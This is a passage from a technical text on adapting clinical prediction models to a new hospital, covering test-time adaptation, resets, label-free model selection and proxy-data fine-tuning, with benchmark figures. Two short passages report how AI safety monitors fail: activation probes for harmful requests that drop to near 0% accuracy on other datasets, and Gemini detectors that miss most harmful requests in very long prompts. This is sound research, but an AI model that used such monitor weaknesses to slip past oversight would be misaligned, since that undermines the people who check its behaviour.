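where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. A prediction of 70% sepsis and 30% no sepsis has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and one of 99% and 1% has 0.08. The motivation is that confident predictions are more often correct. Tent works as follows:

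1. Discard the source values of μ and σ, and freeze all parameters except γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the total.
2. For each batch, compute μ and σ from the batch and make the predictions.
3. Change γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy.
4. Use the new γ and β for the next batch.

The entropy formula does not include the true outcome, so a wrong prediction lowers the entropy as much as an equally confident right one. If the model gives every patient a 100% probability of having no sepsis, the no-sepsis class contributes −(1 × log 1) = 0 for each patient, and the sepsis class also contributes 0. The total entropy is then 0, the lowest possible value. The model can therefore minimise the objective by predicting the same class with certainty for every patient, regardless of their data. Updating only a few parameters in small steps makes this solution harder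 to reach but does not rule it out.

Minimising entropy is a doubtful objective for risk models. The right prediction for hospital A's patients with low blood pressure is a 24% risk of death, but Tent would push it towards 0% or 100%. Tent suits tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where the input nearly always determines the answer.

Self-training can work very well on tasks such as classifying corrupted images. Wang and colleagues used it to reduce the error from 40.8% to 14.3% on the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Recomputing the normalisation statistics alone reduced the error to 17.3%, so most of the gain came from this simpler step. Domain-adversarial training, which also used the source data, had an error of 18.3%.

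Tent failed when the starting model was poor. A model trained on handwritten digits misclassified 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%. A method that trained on both sets of images together reduced it to 38.7%. Tent may also do little for networks without batch normalisation. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) found no consistent gain from Tent on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and suggested the lack of batch normalisation as a possible reason.

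### Harm from mild shifts

Adaptation can also make a good model slightly worse. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested Tent on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. For each combination, they used 10,000 images in batches of 200 and started from a fresh copy of the source model.

Tent raised accuracy by 13.29 percentage points on average. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 81.4% at the highest severity, but only from 86.9% to 90.9% at the lowest. Tent did worse than no adaptation in six of the 75 combinations: the three mildest levels of altered brightness and the mildest level each of fog, altered contrast and defocus blur. The source model was already at least 90% accurate in those six, so there was little for adaptation to correct.

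The largest of these losses was only 1.14 points, so a team that expects severe shifts might well accept the risk, though one that expects mostly mild shifts has less to gain. Recomputing the statistics without changing γ and β also did worse than no adaptation, in seven combinations.

### One image at a time

In the same study, accuracy on a subset of corruptions was 68.5% without adaptation, 83.8% with Tent using batches of 32 images, and 85.1% with Tent using batches of 128. Batches of 32 were therefore large enough to be useful, but adaptation is harder for a clinic that sees one patient at a time.

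Some networks use group or layer normalisation, which normalises each case separately and so does not need batch statistics. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) found these networks more stable with small batches, mixed shifts and unequal class frequencies. They still often failed, which shows that the entropy objective can fail even when a network does not use batch statistics.

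Whether self-training fails can depend on the order in which the data arrive, so one successful trial is weak evidence that a method is safe. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) adapted a network with group normalisation to foggy ImageNet-C images, one image at a time, and repeated the test 100 times with the images in different orders. Tent's accuracy fell below 5% in every run. Three newer methods fell below 5% in 33, 62 and 66 runs. Two older methods that filter out uncertain predictions, EATA and SAR, never fell that low, and neither did the paper's own method, which pulls features towards fixed reference points for each class.

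Class order also affected the accuracy of some methods. When each class arrived in one block, EATA's average accuracy over 15 corruptions fell from 38.2% to 30.8%, even though the model restarted from its source parameters for each corruption. Without restarts, average accuracy fell from 27.3% to 7.6%.

### Long streams and periodic resets

Early tests of test-time adaptation were usually short, so Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a longer benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), to find out what happens when adaptation continues. Each run contains 7.5 million ImageNet photographs. Every photograph has two corruptions, and over successive photographs one gradually fades while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. To keep the difficulty constant, the researchers chose combinations on which an unadapted network has about the same accuracy, which is 34%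 in the easy version, 17% in the medium and 2% in the hard. Each version has nine runs, one for each pairing of three speeds of change with three orders of corruptions.

Press and colleagues say a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. They compared existing methods with RDumb, a deliberately simple method that adapts by lowering entropy on selected images and resets the model to its source parameters after every 1,000 batches of 64.

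| Average accuracy on CCC | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA (averaged teacher) | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb (periodic resets) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Batch-normalisation adaptation remained stable because it computes new statistics for each batch and keeps no learned changes, whereas Tent keeps all of its updates, so errors accumulate. CoTTA collapsed despite using an averaged teacher and restoring 0.1% of the parameters at each step. EATA was protected here by its penalty on movement away from the source parameters, but when the network was a vision transformer instead, it scored 38.5% on the medium version, against 42.0% without adaptation.

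Resets work because models adapt faster than they collapse. The accuracy of the entropy method used in RDumb peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, then declined more slowly than it had risen. Resetting every 1,000 batches therefore removes the accumulated errors and requires only a short period of relearning. On separate test corruptions, accuracy was similar with resets every 1,000 batches (46.7%) and every 2,000 (46.4%), but only 42.1% with resets every 125.

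Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse in a stream of 256 batches, but a CCC run has about 117,000 batches, so the two results don't conflict. A hospital that tests an adaptive model for a week could likewise miss a failure that takes months to develop.

### When and where to reset

A fixed schedule may reset a model that is working well or leave a failing one in use. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, instead reset when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. For each batch they average the model's raw class scores, convert the averages into probabilities p̄_c, and compute

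C = Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c

C is the negative of the entropy, so it reaches its maximum of 0 when all the probability is on one class. When C exceeds its running average, the method resets only the layers nearest the output, where corruption from wrong labels tends to begin. It resets more layers when C is further above the average. A penalty also pulls important parameters back towards values learned earlier in the stream.

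Lim and colleagues added either periodic resets or their own scheme to ROID, an existing adaptation method. On the hard version of CCC, accuracy was 12.5% without resets, 15.4% with periodic resets and 22.2% with their scheme. The differences were smaller on the easy version, where the three figures were 49.9%, 49.7% and 51.4%. When the duration of each corruption varied at random, periodic resets slightly reduced accuracy on the hard version, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while their scheme raised it to 21.6%.

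A model's predictions can concentrate on one class without the model having collapsed, since a ward may admit mostly septic patients for a week. Lim and colleagues argue that a reset does little harm in such cases because batches dominated by one class are poor training data anyway. In a test on a concatenated version of ImageNet-C, their method scored 49.1% when images of the same class tended to arrive together and 49.5% when they did not.

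*RDumb++* (2026) supports flexible timing. It resets the model when it detects a sudden change in the predictions, and it improved on fixed resets by 3 to 5 percentage points on the medium version of CCC, but its thresholds need tuning and may differ between datasets. Lim and colleagues also tuned their settings, using a small part of CCC's hard version, although they kept the same settings for every dataset. A hospital without labels cannot compare settings this way.

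### The time that adaptation takes

In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) measured how much time adaptation adds when predictions have a deadline. On their graphics card, an unadapted network took 38.7 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 images, and Tent took 97.1 milliseconds. Tent spent most of the extra time after the prediction, updating the parameters for the next batch.

In one test, a new batch arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, and batches the system could not process in time counted as wrong. Tent processed 41.2% of the batches and classified 40.3% of the images in them correctly, for an overall accuracy of 16.6%. The unadapted network scored 18.2%. Batch-normalisation adaptation, which adds about one or two milliseconds per batch, scored 30.8%. When batches arrived at a quarter of that rate, the ranking of methods was nearly the same as without a deadline.

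This overhead matters for a camera on a production line or a monitor that analyses a continuous signal, but hardly at all for the fourteen-day model, which makes one prediction per admission.

### Where self-training is a reasonable choice

Self-training needs a starting model that is right about most target cases, and classes that form separate groups. It also needs the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) limits its survey of the field to covariate shift, where this relation does not change. If a new treatment at B halves the risk for certain patients, a model that trains on its own predictions will keep predicting the old risk.

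The set of classes must not change either. If patients arrive with a new virus, a model that can only predict influenza or bacterial pneumonia will misclassify them. Lowering the entropy of its predictions then makes the model more confident in those wrong answers.

Test-time adaptation also requires permission to change the model while it is in use, apart from any legal limits. The model making predictions in March is not the one B's staff checked in January. The staff can keep a locked copy of the original and run both on the same patients. If the two models disagree increasingly often, the staff know to investigate, although the disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. They can also undo the changes by going back to the copy.

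If the model must stay locked during deployment, B can still self-train it beforehand, but the frozen version needs to be tested separately. When Sreeram and colleagues adapted a network with Tent for one second and then froze it, its accuracy fell to 0.1%, because the stored normalisation statistics had not had time to stabilise. A version of SHOT that kept the source statistics stayed at 32.2%.

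## Choosing an adaptation method without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings to choose, such as the cap on importance weights, the strength of alignment, or when to stop training. Developers normally try several values and keep the model that does best on a validation set of labelled cases held back from training. Hospital B has no labelled cases to hold back. It could use hospital A's, but that would select for models that suit A's patients.

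The number of candidate models grows quickly. Xiong and colleagues compared adaptation algorithms on medical images, training each algorithm at three strengths and saving 50 snapshots per run. Nine algorithms produced 1,350 candidates for a single pair of brain-scan datasets.

Researchers have often chosen models using target labels, which a real deployment would lack. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes this as the usual practice in papers that propose new algorithms. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that the results for every method in one of its comparisons still came from models chosen by target accuracy. A hospital without labels should expect lower accuracy than such results suggest.

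### Substitutes for a validation set

Several scores can rank candidate models without target labels. Importance-weighted validation measures error on held-out source cases, weighted to resemble the target. Take the earlier example, in which half of B's patients but only 10% of A's are old, and compare two models:

| | Young | Old | Average at A | Average at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 30% | 12% | 20% |
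| Model 2 | 14% | 18% | 14.4% | 16% |

Ordinary validation at A would select model 1. Weighting A's patients to match B's age mix gives the figures in the last column and leads to selecting model 2, the better choice for B. Like weighted training, the method assumes covariate shift and support overlap. A few very large weights can make the estimate unreliable.

Deep embedded validation (DEV), which You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, introduced, tries to reduce this noise. It calculates the weights from the adapted network's internal features, which usually overlap more than the raw inputs do. It also uses the fact that the weights should average 1. If w is a case's weight and ℓ its loss, then

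estimated target loss = average(wℓ) + η (average(w) − 1), where η = −Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w)

Suppose that, by chance, 14 of 100 held-out patients at A are old instead of the expected 10. Their weights average 1.18, and model 1's weighted error is 26%. With η at −0.325, the correction subtracts about 6 points and returns the estimate to the true 20%.

Kaichao You and colleagues tested DEV on VisDA, a benchmark in which a model learns from computer-rendered images and then classifies photographs. Settings chosen with DEV gave 72.4% accuracy, almost the same as the 72.6% from settings chosen with target labels. Ordinary source validation led to 66.4%. Importance weighting without DEV's changes led to only 54.7%, because the two kinds of image were so different that the weights became unstable.

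A simpler method is to select the model with the lowest prediction entropy on the target data, meaning the one whose predictions are most confident. Tent adapts models by minimising this same entropy, so the score is biased towards models adapted this way and can rank them highly even when their confident predictions are wrong.

Circular validation tests whether an adaptation can be undone:

1. Adapt a model from A to B and predict outcomes for B's patients.
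2. Treat those predictions as B's labels, and hide A's real labels.
3. Adapt a second model from B back to A, using the same method and settings.
4. Compare the second model's predictions for A's patients with their real labels.

If the first adaptation scrambled the classes, the second model will probably do badly at A, but adapting back to A can also reverse a consistent mistake. In the earlier temperature example, subtracting each hospital's average produced a model that was right about everyone at A and wrong about everyone at B. Adapting back to A applies the same subtraction and recovers all of A's labels, so circular validation gives this model a perfect score. DEV does too, because the adjusted temperatures have the same distribution at both hospitals and every weight is 1.

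### How well the scores predict accuracy

Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, tested these scores on 20 "shallow" adaptation methods, which work on fixed features instead of training a neural network to learn them. The benchmark has 51 real shifts from eight datasets of images, text, tables and brain signals. To imitate a deployment, the researchers used nested cross-validation:

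1. Set aside 20% of the source and target cases for the final test.
2. Split the remaining cases into training and validation parts, five times over. Train with each setting, and score the results without target labels.
3. Choose the setting with the best average score and train again on all the cases outside the final test.
4. Use the target labels to measure accuracy on the final test cases.

They repeated the whole procedure for five different test sets. The correlations between each score and true target accuracy were as follows:

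| Score | What it measures | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Circular validation | Recovery of source labels after adapting there and back | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | Weighted accuracy on source cases | 0.56 |
| MixVal | Consistency of predictions on mixtures of target cases | 0.34 |
| DEV | Weighted source accuracy, using learned features | 0.06 or less |
| Soft neighbourhood density | Entropy of the similarities between target predictions | 0.06 or less |
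| Prediction entropy | Confidence on target cases | 0.06 or less |

Even when either of the two best scores was close to 1, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The correlations also pool results from different datasets, so a score may correlate well partly because it is higher on easy datasets. B needs a score that ranks models on its own patients, which is harder.

DEV did poorly in this benchmark despite its success on VisDA. One possible reason is that it was designed for networks that learn new features, which most methods in the benchmark do not do. However, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), an earlier comparison of neural networks, found that choosing models without labels usually reduced accuracy by more than the best method improved it over the baseline. Discarding models with low source accuracy reduced this loss but did not eliminate it.

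In SKADA-Bench, some methods lost up to 10% of accuracy when tuned without target labels rather than with them. Kernel mean matching and two forms of optimal transport lost the most, perhaps because they have more settings or are more sensitive to them. The published results may still be slightly optimistic, because Lalou and colleagues used the tuning score that gave each method the highest average target accuracy on the real datasets. A hospital could not make that choice from its own unlabelled data.

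### Simple methods did best on average

The best average rank in SKADA-Bench went to linear optimal transport, which matches means and covariances much as CORAL does. CORAL itself came second. Both ranked well ahead of the source-only model. These are some of the accuracies:

| | Newsgroup posts | Amazon reviews | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| KLIEP (reweighting) | 60% | 69% | 55% |
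| CORAL | 73% | 70% | 62% |
| Linear optimal transport | 82% | 70% | 61% |
| Optimal transport with class information | 97% | 68% | 52% |

The most flexible method in the table gained 38 points on newsgroup posts but lost accuracy on the other two datasets. A linear transformation is less able to match the wrong cases, so it gains less when conditions are good but rarely lowers accuracy by much. Without labels to show which situation applies, the linear transformation may be the better choice.

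Most reweighting methods performed about as well as the source-only model, so they were fairly safe but seldom useful. Lalou and colleagues suggest that support overlap failed on several datasets, and that tuning then favoured nearly equal weights.

The researchers also tested neural-network methods on four of the datasets. Minimum class confusion, which penalizes a network for splitting its predicted probability between classes, raised accuracy on all three image collections, for example from 58% to 66% on Office-Home. On the brain signals, where data were scarce, the source-only network scored 54%, minimum class confusion 53% and domain-adversarial training 41%.

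### Unlabelled data from real applications

Many adaptation benchmarks use artificial shifts, such as from photographs to sketches. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more realistic benchmark, WILDS 2.0, which adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets. Its tasks include finding tumours in tissue from a new hospital and identifying animals photographed by new wildlife cameras.

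Most methods did no better than ordinary training on the labelled source data. The only clear gains came on two image classification datasets, one of tumour slides and one of satellite pictures of land use. On the tumour slides, the baseline, ordinary training with altered copies of the images, reached 82.0% accuracy. Noisy Student reached 86.7%, and SwAV, which first learns to group altered versions of unlabelled images, reached 91.4%. CORAL, domain-adversarial training and simple pseudo-labelling all did worse than the baseline.

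Altering the labelled images produced a large gain by itself. Without these alterations, ordinary training reached only 70.8% on the tumour slides. They included colour changes that imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue. If only the adapted model is trained with them, an improvement that needs no target data could be mistaken for an effect of adaptation.

The unlabelled examples may have contained useful information despite the poor results. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 34.8% for the baseline and 37.8% for Noisy Student. Supplying the true labels for the extra images raised accuracy to 58.7%.

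These methods also had an advantage that B would lack, because Sagawa and colleagues tuned them on labelled validation data from a third setting, such as a hospital that was neither the source nor the target. Faulty implementations do not explain the failures either, since all the methods except CORAL beat ordinary training on a standard shift from photographs to sketches.

### Better starting networks leave less to gain

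Most image models start from a backbone, a network that has already learned general visual features from a large dataset. *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) compared adaptation methods using the same backbones and training code. This was necessary because source-only accuracy, which is measured without adaptation and so should not depend on the method, varied considerably across the methods' original implementations.

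On a shift from photographs to clip art, the best adaptation method improved accuracy by 20% relative to the source-only model when both used ResNet-50, an older backbone. With Swin, a newer backbone, the relative gain was 7%. The source-only Swin model reached 55.5% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for a leading adaptation method with ResNet-50, so changing the backbone helped as much as using a complex algorithm.

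Pretraining data also affected accuracy. For a shift from bird photographs to bird drawings, pretraining on a million nature images instead of a million general ones raised source-only accuracy from 50.2% to 58.8%. A team can choose pretraining data before it has any target data, provided it knows what the task will be.

More unlabelled target data made little difference. In most cases, accuracy with a quarter of the target images was within one percentage point of accuracy with all of them, whereas doubling the labelled source data raised accuracy by as much as 10%. Kalluri and colleagues used each method's default settings because tuning would have been impractical, so some methods might have done better with the newer backbones if they had been tuned.

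Large pretrained vision models have reduced the gains further. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) compares two ways to train DINOv2, a large vision model, for street-scene segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. The first is fine-tuning on source labels alone, and the second is a strong self-training method that also uses unlabelled target images.

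The measure of accuracy is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to that class by the number that either belong to the class or are assigned to it, then averages the results over all classes. The target dataset was Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs.

| Labelled source data | Source-only | With adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
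| One synthetic dataset (GTA5) | 71.8 | 79.8 | 8.0 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | 1.8 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA and SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | 4.9 |
| One real dataset (BDD) | 77.7 | 80.3 | 2.6 |
| Three real datasets | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Adaptation helped most when the source data were limited. When the source-only model was trained on three real datasets, the streets in them were already so varied that adaptation did not improve it.

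The third row is an important exception. Replacing one synthetic dataset with another lowered the source-only model's score by 3.8 points but the adapted model's by only 0.7. When Englert and colleagues also used more varied unlabelled target images, the adapted model scored 82.2, a gain of 6.3 points. A developer without target labels may not know which synthetic dataset is better, so adaptation can be worth using to limit the harm from a poor choice.

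A small number of target labels often helped more than adaptation. With the three synthetic datasets in the second row, fine-tuning on 186 labelled Cityscapes images, one-sixteenth of the total, raised the source-only model from 79.7 to 83.0. Combining those labels with adaptation gave 85.1, the same as full supervision. Englert and colleagues doubt that the extra two points from adaptation usually justify the added complexity in self-driving cars. That judgement may not apply to hospitals, where varied labelled data are harder to obtain. The study also covered only one task and one main adaptation method.

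### Choosing by agreement or with a few labels

Work from 2026 suggests that model selection is still a serious obstacle. Across eleven medical shifts, Xiong and colleagues found that the best available model had an average accuracy of 84.5%, counting both classes equally. They tested 13 label-free scores for selecting a model, and the models chosen using the best score for each shift averaged 78.2%. Someone without target labels would probably do worse, because they could not know which score to trust.

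Part of this gap may be due to chance. The researchers used the same target cases to pick the best model and to report its accuracy, and the brain-scan sets had only about 100 each. Among more than a thousand candidates, some will do unusually well on 100 scans by chance. Chance is less likely to explain the largest gap, 10.6 points, because it occurred on a much larger collection of children's chest X-rays.

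The scores were more useful for tuning one algorithm than for comparing several. On one shift between Alzheimer's datasets, the rank correlation between source accuracy and target accuracy was 0.57 among snapshots of a single algorithm, but −0.04 among the leading snapshots of all the algorithms.

The source-only model also has snapshots to choose between, which complicates the comparison with adaptation. On the same shift, its best snapshot reached 88.2% accuracy, but finding it required target labels. A variant of DEV chose a source-only snapshot with 80.9% accuracy and an adapted model with 85.7%. When InfoMax, another score, was used to choose, the source-only model did better, with 84.2% against 83.2% for the adapted one.

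The same group proposed a way to combine the scores. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, treat the candidates as a panel of voters:

1. Within each algorithm, let every score nominate its preferred snapshot.
2. For each target case, average the nominated models' predicted probabilities and take the most probable class as a reference label.
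3. Deploy the single candidate that agrees most with the reference labels, giving each class equal importance.

Over seven medical shifts, this method left an average gap of 6.4 points to the best available model, compared with 9.3 points for the best individual score. It beat every individual score on five of the seven shifts. But training the candidates is slow. One run on brain scans took 6 to 15 hours, so training nine algorithms at three strengths each would take roughly 160 to 400 hours, before any repetition for cross-validation.

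Agreement also cannot be used to detect a mistake that most of the models share. If B's blood test reads high and most candidates flag too many patients, the reference labels will contain the same false alarms, and the method will favour a model that raises them.

Labelling a few target cases avoids this weakness. In the eleven-shift study, the researchers labelled between 5 and 25 brain scans, or between 1% and 5% of the validation images in the other datasets, and chose the model that was most accurate on them. Using the fewest labels gave an average accuracy of 74.8%, worse than the best label-free scores, because many models look equally good on five scans. Using the most labels gave 79.5%. Labelling even 1% of the images can be a lot of work, since for one dataset this meant more than 260 X-rays.

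Other researchers have also used labels. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) uses a separate validation set to choose settings, and describes similar work in which researchers labelled 300 target samples. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) starts from the agreement between models and can then collect labels for selected cases. You et al. had already objected that training on target labels often works better than using them only for selection. B could use labels for both training and selection if it keeps some labelled patients out of training.

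### Predicting accuracy before adapting

B may also have to choose between several hospitals that could supply the source data. Training every algorithm on every source would take a long time, so Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, propose a score that needs no adaptation. A pretrained network converts all the images into features, and the average direction of each source class's features becomes that class's centre. For each target image, let d₁ be the distance to the nearest centre and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. The Potential Adaptability Score is then

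PAS = average over target images of (d₂ − d₁) / d₂

An image at distances of 0.3 and 0.6 from two classes contributes 0.5, while one at 0.5 and 0.6 contributes only 0.17 because it could plausibly belong to either class. B would choose the source and pretrained network with the highest average.

Across four image benchmarks, PAS had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the accuracy of various methods after adaptation. A divergence based on how easily a classifier can tell source from target had a correlation of −0.16. For adaptation to work well, target images evidently must fall near distinct source classes as well as look similar to the source images.

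The figure of 0.88 again comes from pooling easy and difficult datasets. For individual targets, which is closer to B's situation, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. PAS was less reliable on ImageCLEF, where many photographs contain several objects. A photograph may lie close to the centre for one object but be labelled as another. PAS assumes the nearest class is the right one, so it would also miss a complete reversal of the labels. Diniz and colleagues tested it only on images.

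### Whether benchmarks understate well-chosen methods

A benchmark average includes many cases in which a method faces a shift it was not designed for. An analyst who knows what changed might therefore do better than the averages suggest. SKADA-Bench allows a check, because it also includes four simulated shifts of known types:

| Simulated shift | Source-only | A method suited to the shift | Trained on target labels |
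|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 88% | 89% (kernel mean matching) | 92% |
| Label shift | 85% | 86% (class reweighting) | 93% |
| The inputs of each class move | 66% | 82% (optimal transport) | 82% |
| Only some combinations of inputs remain informative | 19% | 62% (transfer component analysis) | 98% |

The last two rows support the objection. Optimal transport recovered all the lost accuracy when its assumptions held, and transfer component analysis, which looks for combinations of features that match across settings, gained 43 points. Knowing the type of shift also prevents serious mistakes. Under label shift, the same form of optimal transport reduced accuracy from 85% to 60%, as expected of a method that forces unequal classes to match.

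Reweighting, however, gained only about one point on the shifts it was designed for. The classifier was probably too flexible for the weights to matter, as with Byrd and Lipton's neural networks. When Lalou and colleagues used a linear classifier instead, reweighting did significantly better than no adaptation. The right method therefore depends on the model as well as the shift.

A method that works on a simulated shift can still fail on real data. Transfer component analysis scored 2% on Office-Home, compared with 56% for the source-only model. The simulations had two inputs and one type of change at a time, while a hospital's records have dozens of inputs and may change in several ways at once. Transport is worth trying if B's staff know that a new scanner has altered the images but not the mix of patients. If they know only that the inputs look different, a linear method or the source-only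 model is safer.

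## Fine-tuning on proxy data

The methods so far learn only from hospital A's labels and hospital B's unlabelled inputs. Fine-tuning on proxy data continues training the finished model on data that stand in for B's missing labels, usually in small steps so that the model keeps most of what it learned at A.

| Proxy data | Example at hospital B | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| True labels from a similar population | Last year's admissions and deaths at a neighbouring hospital, C | The same record means the same risk at C and B |
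| A substitute outcome that arrives sooner | Transfer to intensive care within a day | Transfer has the same relation to death for every kind of patient |
| Simulated or machine-labelled examples | A's records with B's monitor error added, or diagnoses that a language model extracts from doctors' notes | Errors in the simulation or the labels do not depend on the kind of patient |
| A self-supervised task on B's own inputs | Predicting one blood test from the rest of the record | Features that help with this task also help to predict death |

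Training improves the model on the proxy task whether or not the condition in the last column holds, so low error on held-out proxy data is weak evidence that the model works at B.

### Labels from a similar population

Hospital C's labels are real outcomes, but they can still be misleading. If C sends its sickest patients to a specialist centre and loses track of them, its records will miss deaths among those patients and make severe illness look less deadly than it is.

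A model fine-tuned on one population can be much less accurate on another, even when the task is the same. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues fine-tuned an image network to sort satellite pictures into 62 types of land use, using labels from North America. It correctly classified 56.5% of new North American pictures, but only 32.0% of pictures from Africa and Europe.

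Borrowed labels are especially risky when each class comes from a different dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, taking each kind from a different dataset. The classifiers read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Their accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets. On two other collections of harmful requests, one classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.5% and 0.4%, meaning it labelled nearly all of them harmless.

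The classifiers had mostly learned the phrasing of the requests in each dataset. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content with innocent content but kept the grammar, the classifiers still labelled most of the requests harmful, and accuracy was between 8% and 37%. Rephrasing the same innocent requests brought accuracy back to between 83% and 100%. The same problem could arise if B took its examples of patients who died from C and its examples of survivors from A, because a model could then predict death from the hospital alone.

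With labels from several other hospitals, B can train on all but one and test on the one left out. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used this design with 13 collections of requests. Adding a short instruction asking the language model to classify each request raised the classifiers' average AUC on unseen collections by up to about 4 points. The meaningless class names "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". Leaving out one hospital at a time gives a more realistic estimate than testing on hospitals already in the training data, though B may differ from the other hospitals more than they differ from each other.

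### A substitute outcome that arrives sooner

Write z for a transfer to intensive care within a day and y for a death within fourteen days. The risk of death is then

p(y|x) = p(z|x) p(y|z, x) + p(no z|x) p(y|no z, x)

Suppose that 20% of transferred patients and 2% of the others die, regardless of what else is in their records. A patient with a 30% chance of transfer then has a 7.4% risk of death, and one with a 60% chance has a 12.8% risk. A model that predicts transfers therefore ranks patients correctly by their risk of death, and the same calculation converts its predictions into that risk.

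But doctors may decide against intensive care for very frail patients who are unlikely to benefit from it. If doctors transfer only 5% of these patients, the same conversion puts their estimated risk of death at 2.9%, even if 30% of them die. Collecting more transfer records would not help, because the model already predicts transfers correctly.

A proxy outcome can mislead on a large scale. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help. Algorithms of this kind affect millions of patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Signs of uncontrolled illness showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Because of unequal access to care, less money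 was spent on Black patients, so their predicted costs understated their needs. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A more accurate cost model would not have solved the problem. Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year per chronic illness on one group of patients and $700 on another, and offers help to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000. Patients in the first group would qualify with seven illnesses, while those in the second would need ten. A model that predicted every bill exactly would still have this bias, and it would score perfectly when tested against actual bills. The bias doesn't depend on a shift between settings, so it would also affect the hospital that built the model.

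B can check its own substitute by following one group of admissions for fourteen days. The staff can then take patients with the same predicted chance of transfer and compare death rates between frail and robust patients, between ethnic groups, and between any other groups that doctors may treat differently.

### Simulated examples and machine-written labels

If B's monitors read two points high, developers can add two points to the oxygen readings in A's records, keep A's labels and train on the result. This simulation changes only the measurements, so the labels stay correct. A simulation rarely captures everything that matters, and some are better than others, as the synthetic street scenes showed.

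A model can also overfit to the simulation. In one test in *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of artificially distorted photographs, a large vision model was trained on images with exactly the same distortions. Its accuracy rose substantially, but probably because it learned "spurious" features, patterns that a person would not use to recognise the object. Real photographs of poor quality may lack these features. Developers can partly check for this problem by leaving one kind of distortion out of training and testing the model on it.

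Machine-written labels raise a different problem, because labelling errors distort the risks. A language model can read thousands of doctors' notes in a few hours and record which patients had sepsis, and B can train a smaller model on its answers. The share of patients that the language model labels septic follows the same equation as the sepsis model's flag rate. If it misses 20% of septic patients and wrongly labels 5% of the others in every group, a group with a true risk of 10% gets a labelled risk of 12.5%, and a group with a true risk of 50% gets 42.5%. The groups are still ranked correctly, and anyone who knows the two error rates can recover the true risks.

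Errors that depend on the kind of patient do more damage. Suppose the language model wrongly labels as septic 40% of the patients who have an infected wound but not sepsis. If the true risk of sepsis among all patients with infected wounds is 10%, their labelled risk is 44%, and a model trained on the labels will learn to predict the higher figure. Labelling more notes will only bring its predictions closer to 44%, and testing it against other labels from the same language model won't reveal the error.

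Language models' error rates can vary widely with the type of input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested several of Google's models as detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short requests, but 14.1% of short, legitimate questions about cybersecurity. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.4% of harmful requests in short prompts and 55.4% in very long ones. A classifier trained to reproduce Flash Lite's answers on very long prompts would therefore learn to treat most harmful ones as harmless.

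B can measure both error rates by having doctors check some of the labels separately for each kind of patient. With 200 non-septic wound patients, a false-label rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. A single random sample of all patients might include too few wound patients to show the problem.

### Continued pretraining on unlabelled data

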